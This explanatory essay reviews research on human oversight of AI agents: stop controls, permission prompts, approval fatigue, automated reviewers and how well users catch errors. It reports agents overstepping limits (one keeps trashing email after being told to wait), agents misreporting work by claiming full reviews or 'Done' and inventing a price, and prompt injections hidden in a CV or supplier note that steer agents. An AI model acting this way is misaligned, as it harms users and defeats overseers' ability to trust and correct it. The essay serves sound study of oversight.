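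In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". Experience also encourages this mistake. Weeks of good results on a small inbox gave her a reason to trust the agent, but the larger inbox then caused a fault that had never occurred with the small one. The growth of auto-approve among experienced Claude Code users may reflect well-founded trust, but an agent that has earned trust on one kind of task can fail on another.

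Software could have enforced a confirmation prompt before every bulk deletion, or a rule against deleting email, and neither would have depended on the agent remembering anything. Supporters of supervision can reply that Yue's stop control was bad, and that a better one would have let her end the run from her phone at 6:01.

### A stop control that works

Users could stop an OpenClaw run by chat. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* includes the old list of words that worked: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", plus the command "/stop". A word on the list worked only if it was the whole message. If Yue's copy used this list, "stop" would have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" would have gone to the model as an ordinary message.

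The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". In its tests, "do not do that" was still supposed to have no effect, but OpenClaw (2026) also lists that phrase among the additions in version 2026.2.24, whose number is the date of the day after Willison's post. The notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her orders to stop are now on the list of stop phrases.

A longer list of stop phrases helps only people who type one of them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* still requires a standalone phrase, so "stop deleting my emails" would go to the model as an ordinary message. By default, the model receives such messages at its next step and may or may not stop. Users can instead choose a setting that ends the current run when any new message arrives. This is much safer for someone watching an agent work on their inbox, because they don't have to remember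 the right words in a panic.

Stopping the agent may also leave some of its work running. In OpenClaw, "/stop" ends the current run and any sub-agents the agent has started to handle parts of the task. Programs it has left running in the background need a separate command, which the documentation tells users to ask the agent to issue. A user who has just lost confidence in the agent therefore has to rely on it again. Anthropic sees a related difficulty in Claude Code, where several sub-agents can work at once, so the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow.

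### Time to step in

Even a perfect stop button can't prevent the damage an agent does before the user notices a problem. The total damage depends on how fast the agent works and how long the user takes to notice, understand and stop it. If an agent trashes 50 emails a minute, and the user takes two minutes to notice and three more to stop it, the agent will trash 250 emails. A better button might cut the three minutes to a few seconds, but the first 100 emails would still be in the trash.

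Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, which gives a person little time to follow the work and object. The longest one in a thousand turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Anthropic's API data also show less human involvement in complex tasks, where it was visible in 67% of tool calls, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

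Designers can give users more time to intervene by making the agent pause at the right moments. An email agent could move 20 messages, show them to the user and wait for an answer before continuing. Yue would then have lost at most 20 messages before she could respond. Software has to enforce both the pause and the limit, because her agent had been told to wait and didn't.

Supervision also depends on what the user sees at the checkpoint. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, the most frequent fault was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In one case, the agent listed 4 July as the date it had chosen for a hotel booking, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who read only the list would have had no reason to step in.

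### Actions that can be undone

Supervising the task means accepting some mistakes because the user can repair them, so it depends heavily on undo. Yue's agent moved messages to the trash, where most email services keep them for a while, so she may have been able to get them back. Five minutes of permanent deletion would have been far more serious.

Undo may also cover less than users expect. Claude Code can rewind a session to an earlier point, but according to Anthropic's documentation, this restores only files Claude edited directly, not files changed by shell commands. If a user sees Claude delete a folder with a shell command, stopping it and rewinding won't bring the folder back, so the user will need another copy.

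A record of the agent's actions helps explain a mistake and settle who was responsible, even when the mistake can't be reversed. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, cited Yue's case at a technology conference and called for an audit of everything an agent does from start to finish. She wants to prevent "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm and nobody answers for the harm.

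Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. If an action can't be undone, the check has to come first, which makes it an approval prompt. The lamp seller could let the agent handle the rest of the sale under a plan but would still have to approve the message containing the address.

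## Do people catch a harmful action at the prompt?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 post on auto mode, and 97% according to its August announcement. Neither figure shows how carefully users read the prompts, because most prompts are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99.9%.

The share of prompts that users refuse, R, depends on three things:

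R = q × d + (1 − q) × f

where q is the share of prompts that are harmful, d is the catch rate and f is the share of harmless prompts that users refuse. In August, R was 3%. Suppose q is 0.1%. Users who catch every harmful action would produce that 3% if they also refused 2.9% of the harmless ones. Users who catch none would produce it by refusing 3.0% of the harmless ones. The refusal rate limits the catch rate only when harmful prompts are common. If one in ten were harmful, 3% refusals would mean that users caught at most 30% of them.

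The rise from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence that people are growing more careless. Anthropic doesn't say which months or users either figure covers. Auto mode also became widely available between March and August, so many people who had been answering prompts may have stopped seeing most of them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, who could choose more than one description of how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they should catch dangerous commands much more often than their everyday habits suggest. Testing this requires showing people an action known to be harmful and counting how many refuse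 it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The vendor recorded each answer, and Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode on the same commands.

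The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval: about 12% to 16%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Some testers were evidently reading the commands, since they refused the dangerous command more than four times as often as Claude Code users refuse prompts in general.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 prompts, while auto mode's didn't fall. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the late group may also contain more people who were careless from the start, because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt.

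Fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Testers approved five of every six dangerous commands even near the start of a session, when they were presumably most attentive. On these figures, eliminating fatigue alone would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%.

### Using both checks

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

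| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the user and the reviewer to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the reviewer to a product that relies on prompts would stop many more commands. If a product already has the reviewer, adding prompts would raise the share stopped by about half a percentage point, and users would have to answer every prompt.

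In this test, people and software mostly missed the same commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the software's. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one difficult command, repeated across many sessions, could explain much of this overlap.

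The test also left out knowledge that only the user has. A person may add much more than half a point when the harm depends on that knowledge.

The testers' approval rate is a concern for products that refer doubtful actions to the user, as Meta's Sentinel does. If auto mode had passed its 937 blocked commands to the testers as ordinary prompts, and they had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 85% of them, or about 800. A referral would need to look different from a routine prompt and give the reason for concern. Users might then take it more seriously, but the experiment didn't test this.

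### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer whose command could erase their company's customer records. They were also working on unfamiliar code, where it is harder to tell that a command is out of place, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the study environment could do real damage.

Other features of the test should have made the harmful command easier to catch. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A subtler command would presumably have fooled more testers.

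Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The article describes the participants as professional testers, while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because a developer is more likely to recognise a destructive shell command. The announcement also doesn't report how often either check stopped harmless commands in these sessions. A reviewer can catch more harmful commands simply by blocking more commands overall, but the 0.4% false block rate in Anthropic's March test makes this unlikely to explain most of the 89%.

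Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would catch the next one. One person in seven may read every prompt, or everyone may read about one prompt in seven. Only the first case would let a company find the careful people and give them the checking to do.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Are You Sure?* and also found that few people notice an attack while they are working. They gave 303 people realistic tasks to complete with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one, a hidden note in a CV led the agent to favour that candidate. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. The study measured whether people noticed deception, not how they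 answered approval prompts, so 8.6% isn't a catch rate comparable with 13.6%. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's finding as sponsor bias.

### Why Yan's participants caught more

In Yan's simulated day, people who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

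Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so a participant who had seen two or three of them knew what to look for. Anthropic's testers had only one chance to catch a harmful action, and in the longer sessions it came among dozens of ordinary prompts. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and kept technical tool names behind an icon, so a participant needed no training to understand an offer to buy a $25 lounge pass.

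The participants also had only the assistant to supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish. Each participant saw only 18 prompts, too few to reach the point where Anthropic's testers caught only 5%. Participants had also answered questions about similar actions beforehand, which probably made them watch for actions they didn't want.

The kind of action has the opposite effect, because few people want their files erased, while some of Yan's participants may have wanted the extras they approved. The 59.6% also depends on which seven actions the researcher picked.

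These participants approved about 73% of all their prompts, compared with 97% in Claude Code. Much of that gap exists because Yan gave them more actions to refuse.

### What the prompt shows

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of prompt, which helps to separate the effect of wording from the other differences. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed in email, documents and purchasing. Each person used one kind of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

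In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and it then asks the user for approval to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. If the prompt shows only the recipient and the file name, the user can't tell that the file contains the full invoices.

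Hossain and colleagues added information to the prompts in stages. The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the third but put the user's original restriction first and stated what the action would do given the earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions refused | Median time | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 1.26 |
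| Exact details of the tool call as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s | 1.45 |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s | 1.77 |

People can raise their catch rate just by refusing more of everything, and participants with the fuller prompts did refuse more harmless actions. The last column corrects for this. It comes from signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, and follows from the second and third columns:

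sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

Here d is the catch rate, f is the share of harmless actions refused, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often has a sensitivity of 0. Sensitivity rises at every step in the table, which suggests that the extra information helped people tell harmful actions from harmless ones and didn't just make them warier.

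Only 20 people used each prompt, and the effect of the last step, rearranging the prompt, is the least certain. After statistical adjustment, the rearranged prompt reduced approvals of harmful actions by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts rather than from rearranging the prompt.

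Even with the short description, people caught 45% of harmful actions, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, so plain wording probably doesn't fully explain Yan's higher figure. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful and reviewing was the only task, so the frequency of harmful requests and the reviewers' attention remain strong possible explanations.

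The fuller prompts also take longer to read. People spent 22 seconds longer on the prompt with a log than on the short description, and caught 22.5 percentage points more of the harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and people keep reading as carefully as they did in the study, each additional catch takes about 27 hours of extra reading. If one in 20 is harmful, it takes about 33 minutes. A detailed prompt makes sense for a bank transfer, but a user who got one for every web search would soon stop reading them.

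### Rare targets

Psychologists have long studied how rarity affects detection, mostly by having people search images for a target such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues first tested this, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many kinds of search, rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

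Caruso and colleagues attribute most of the change to where people set their threshold for reporting a target. People who seldom see a target demand more evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. They can still tell targets from other objects about as well as before. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, despite their training.

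The formula for sensitivity gives a rough idea of how people might respond to approval prompts if harmful requests were rare. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the short description had a sensitivity of 1.26 and refused 8.3% of harmless actions. Suppose rarity made them more reluctant to refuse, so that they refused only 1% of harmless actions. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their catch rate would fall from 45% to about 14%. This is close to Anthropic's 13.6% partly by luck, because the 1% is an assumption. At 3%, the catch rate would be about 27%. With the best of the four prompts and 1% false refusals, it would be about 29%, twice the rate with the short description, but people would still miss most harmful actions.

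Someone searching an X-ray for a knife knows what a target looks like and has nothing else to do, but a user at a permission prompt wants to get on with the task, and approving is the quickest way to do so. The laboratory figures may therefore understate how much the rarity of harmful actions matters at a prompt. None of these studies varied that rarity at a prompt, and Hossain and colleagues propose testing this next.

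Lapses of attention may also matter more than the threshold explanation suggests. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter runs of prompts should help, but if users have instead raised their threshold, it would work better to change how likely they think a harmful request is.

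In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards favoured those targets. But when reward and rarity had opposite effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Anthropic's testers would probably have caught more if their own files had been at risk, but this research gives little reason to expect that they would have caught nearly everything.

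### Getting used to prompts

Research on security warnings has found that asking for consent doesn't guarantee an informed answer. Hossain and colleagues summarise three such studies. In 2010 Böhme and Köpsell found that people readily accept a consent dialog that resembles familiar boilerplate. In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of a browser warning depends strongly on its design.

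The second finding is a problem for agents because their prompts tend to share one layout. A seller who has approved thirty replies saying that a lamp is still available will probably approve the next one too, even if it contains an address.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found the same drift toward approval among people who review code written by AI agents. It followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews in open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

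Some of the extra approvals may have been deserved if the agents were writing better code by the end, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes on a given review, far below the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. People may push back more in code review because it is a separate task, with no unfinished job waiting on their answer.

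Attackers can also exploit fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 prompts and then gets worse with each one. An attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time when the system asked for approval of about 88% of routine actions, but always caught it when the system asked for approval of about 26%.

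In the same simulation, asking the reviewer to confirm every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan says this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The simulation also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. If a fresh reviewer catches 17%, as in Anthropic's test, fatigue has much less room to lower the catch rate, and cutting the number of prompts can raise it by about 12 percentage points at most.

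### Reports of damaged files

The 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* can show how the check at the prompt fails, but not how often people catch a harmful action. They date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The paper excludes cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm is described in 158 of the reports, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

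User review contributed to 105 of the reports. Of these, 80 involved auto-approve and 31 had uninformative prompts, with six in both groups. So in about three quarters of the 105, actions had run without anyone reading a prompt. These cases are good evidence that people switch prompts off, but little evidence of how well people answer the prompts they do see.

Prompts that don't reveal the danger are more relevant. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the prompt that it was dangerous. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were visibly dangerous, so their 13.6% measures how often people read and understood the command they were shown.

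The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that asks the user about a command's effects. Suppose an agent builds a program, and a malicious component tries to read the user's private login key. An ordinary prompt shows the build command, which is harmless in most projects. YoloFS lets the build start, then asks whether the build may read that key. Someone who knows nothing about the build can see that it has no reason to read a login key. In tests on 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user than the baseline and had the same success rate. This result doesn't show whether people answer the remaining questions better.

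### What would raise the catch rate

The strongest evidence is for changing what the prompt contains. If it shows the exact details of the action, its effect and any restriction the user has set, people don't have to remember or guess them. Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment comparing prompts with and without most of this information. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and be quick to check.

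Removing prompts helps most if the ones removed are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a filter removes 950 of the harmless ones. The user then sees one harmful prompt in 50, which should reduce fatigue and make harmful prompts less rare. The benefit disappears if the filter also removes the harmful one.

Having an automated reviewer screen actions first can make users less likely to catch the harmful ones that reach them. If the reviewer blocks 89% of harmful actions and the user sees everything it allows, the proportion of harmful requests the user sees falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. Research on rare targets suggests that the user will miss a larger share of them as a result, and the user may pay even less attention if they know software has already checked. It is probably better to send the user only the cases where the reviewer is unsure, and to mark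 them as uncertain.

Slowing people down is less certain to work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including forcing slower responses and adding a second searcher. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays reduced the shift in threshold. Because the evidence is mixed, a countdown on the "allow" button is worth testing before a product relies on it.

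Employers could try something similar to the bursts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes showing approvers planted requests that are materially wrong and having software block them before they take effect. A firm could then measure how often its approvers catch bad requests instead of inferring it from how often they click "allow". The drills would also make bad requests less rare, which might keep approvers alert but lead them to refuse more good requests. Drills seem harder to use in a shopping app, because a customer who gets a fake request to pay a stranger may panic, or may learn that alarming prompts are usually drills and approve a real one.

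## Can users follow what an agent did across a whole task?

A user can approve every step of a task sensibly and still be wrong about how the task went. Suppose the lamp seller comes back later to the message "Sold to Sam for $40, postage paid". To check it, the seller has to work out what happened from the conversation and the receipt, then compare that with the original request, which may have set a minimum price. The hardest part is noticing what is missing, such as a second buyer who offered $55 and never got an answer, because nothing in the agent's message hints at it.

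Earlier steps can also make an ordinary action harmful, as with the invoices in the experiment on four kinds of prompt. Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if it is visible in the action itself, and cumulative if a reviewer has to connect the action to earlier steps. When shown a full log, people approved 10 of 40 local violations and 29 of 80 cumulative ones. When the same facts were organized around the consequence, they approved 7 of 40 and 22 of 80. But when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each prompt. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one well-written sentence can't always explain a long task.

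### The agent's own report

After a task, the easiest thing to read is the agent's final message. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether these messages are accurate by giving 12 AI models five jobs that involved reading a whole folder of files, such as checking a payments service before its release. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread (reading a single line counted as reading the file). In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

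Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that said their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew to look again. The researchers designed the jobs to make it hard for an agent to be thorough, and simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the problem, so these rates shouldn't be applied to short errands.

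An agent can also mislead with a report in which every step is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the misleading claims it examined overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent's changes passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different place from the one the request was tracking. The steps showed real work and test results, so a user could find the failure only by comparing the upload's destination with the request.

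### What people missed in a step-by-step log

A careful user can read the log rather than rely only on the agent's report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that uses a web browser. It shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

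In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. They asked the agent to put a pizza in a shopping cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, the participant and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipe task, and ten of twelve for the aquarium task.

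The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items but the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and made one up. This happened to six people, and only three of them noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

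Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several didn't follow up on their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Professionals seem to work in a similar way. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything.

### A process that looks reasonable

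If the log is too long, a summary might help. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants imagined returning to a finished task and used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answer was right. They could always check the full log too.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
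| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A reasonable approach is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can visit the right website, apply the right method and still read the wrong price. The flowchart mostly showed the approach, which may be why it did worst. The checklist drew attention to whether the answer met each requirement, but some participants found it confusing because it did not follow the order of events. Each summary was also tested on a different set of three tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier.

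This finding raises a concern about having users approve a plan at the start. A user who has already agreed that the steps make sense may be more inclined to accept the result, whatever it is.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. A list below showed the assumptions the agent had made, and clicking any item took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. The agent's answers were wrong in half of the tasks.

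| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, according to a calculation from the published averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when using the ordinary log.

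The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people felt much less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so doubt was a good reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both, so doubt no longer helped them spot wrong answers.

The green ticks may partly explain this, because they presented the agent's assessment of its own work in a more convincing form. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it.

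The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise. The effect on confidence in missed errors was large (0.85 on a standardised scale where 0.8 counts as large), but its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for time saved on caught errors includes zero. Participants could also redo the task themselves in a browser, and many did, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

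### Errors that pass the tests

People might do better if they work alongside the agent on something they understand. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this with programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI's work without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because the task didn't matter much, while others realised only afterwards that they had done it. One carried on until the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which the participant said "snapped me out of it".

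In the main study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so the code was wrong but passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

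Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success made little difference to their confidence, which in the first round averaged 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they hadn't.

Most of them had done some checking, as the record of each task shows.

| How far the checking got | Tasks, out of 71 |
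|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood that result | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect another way, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where participants checked something but nothing that was likely to be wrong. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants misread an on-screen result that exposed the defect.

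### Whether experience helps

Skill in Python seemed to help people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step tasks to an agent were not measurably better at finding its mistakes than people who seldom did.

That is a reason to be cautious about the higher interruption rates among experienced Claude Code users, since practice may teach people when to step in on problems they can see without making them better at finding hidden ones. It also suggests that delegation is riskiest when users are most tempted by it. A user who can't do their own taxes has the most to gain from an agent that can, but is also the least likely to spot an error in the return.

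Feedback also seemed to help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more likely to reveal the defect, and they understood the results better. Some of this improvement may have come from practice with the interface. Feedback didn't improve their sense of when they were wrong, since they remained confident when they missed a defect.

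### Feeling in control and being in control

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how well users think they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is the observable checking they do, such as running a test or opening a file. Effective oversight is whether they found the problem and dealt with it.

A product can do well on perceived oversight (how users feel, measured by customer surveys) and behavioural oversight (what they click, measured by usage data) while its users miss most errors. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under three designs that blocked quite different amounts of overreach, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues increased participants' confidence without helping them catch any more wrong answers.

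Dissanayake and colleagues looked for a sign that software could use to tell when a user had stopped paying attention. They recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. Heart rate and breathing didn't differ between defects that people fixed and defects they missed. People made fewer and smaller eye movements in successful tasks, but this probably reflected differences between people, because the pattern disappeared or reversed in participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other.

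Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants caught the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so taking longer doesn't necessarily mean a user was more careful.

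Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was also more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost one point out of 5 higher for the defect they fixed. The ratings were only useful for comparing one person's answers with each other, because someone who always claims to be thorough may not be.

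### When the agent is deceiving its user

The errors described so far were unintentional, but an attacker who controls the agent can also try to make the result look right. In a study by Li and colleagues, few participants noticed anything unusual. Each participant used the compromised agent for three of nine tasks, such as planning a trip or answering email. The researchers then asked a neutral question about whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

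Each participant worked with one of three warnings.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

The last figure is the most discouraging, because three quarters of users reported nothing unusual even after the software had detected something suspicious and stopped them with a warning. The paper gives the group sizes as roughly 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the differences between warnings are less certain than they look. It also had no task with an honest agent, so it can't show how many people would have answered "unsure" even when nothing was wrong.

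About three quarters of participants said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI. They noticed 8.0% of the attacks, and the less confident participants noticed 8.9%, which is no real difference. Participants who thought during the task that the output didn't match what they expected noticed 24%, compared with 7% for the others. This doesn't show that finding the output odd helped them notice attacks, because noticing an attack is itself a reason to find the output odd.

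Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and several said the warnings made the system seem safe. A visible safety feature can make people feel that somebody has already done the checking, so the green ticks may have had the same effect.

### Evidence that users can check quickly

The interrupting alert helped most when the user could check the output at a glance. Compared with the notice at the start, it raised the share of users who noticed from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 10% to 50% when it searched the web. The share rose only from 8% to 15% for travel planning and from 9% to 15% for email. The results for single tasks come from small groups, but email and travel planning are the kind of work people give to agents with connected accounts.

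Showing users only the parts of the record that matter can make checking easier. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that a typical run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed to check the answer. The rest were scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system, also called HANSEL, uses an AI model to pick out the pages an answer depends on. It opens them as working web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one run, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in nearby Highland Park. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong city in the search box and correct it there.

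Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary list of source links for four others. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the links. They also found the work much less tiring with HANSEL. They got 46 of 56 tasks right with HANSEL and 42 with the links, but that difference is too small to show that HANSEL makes people more accurate. The checklist interface also saved time, and its difference in accuracy was also too small to show an improvement.

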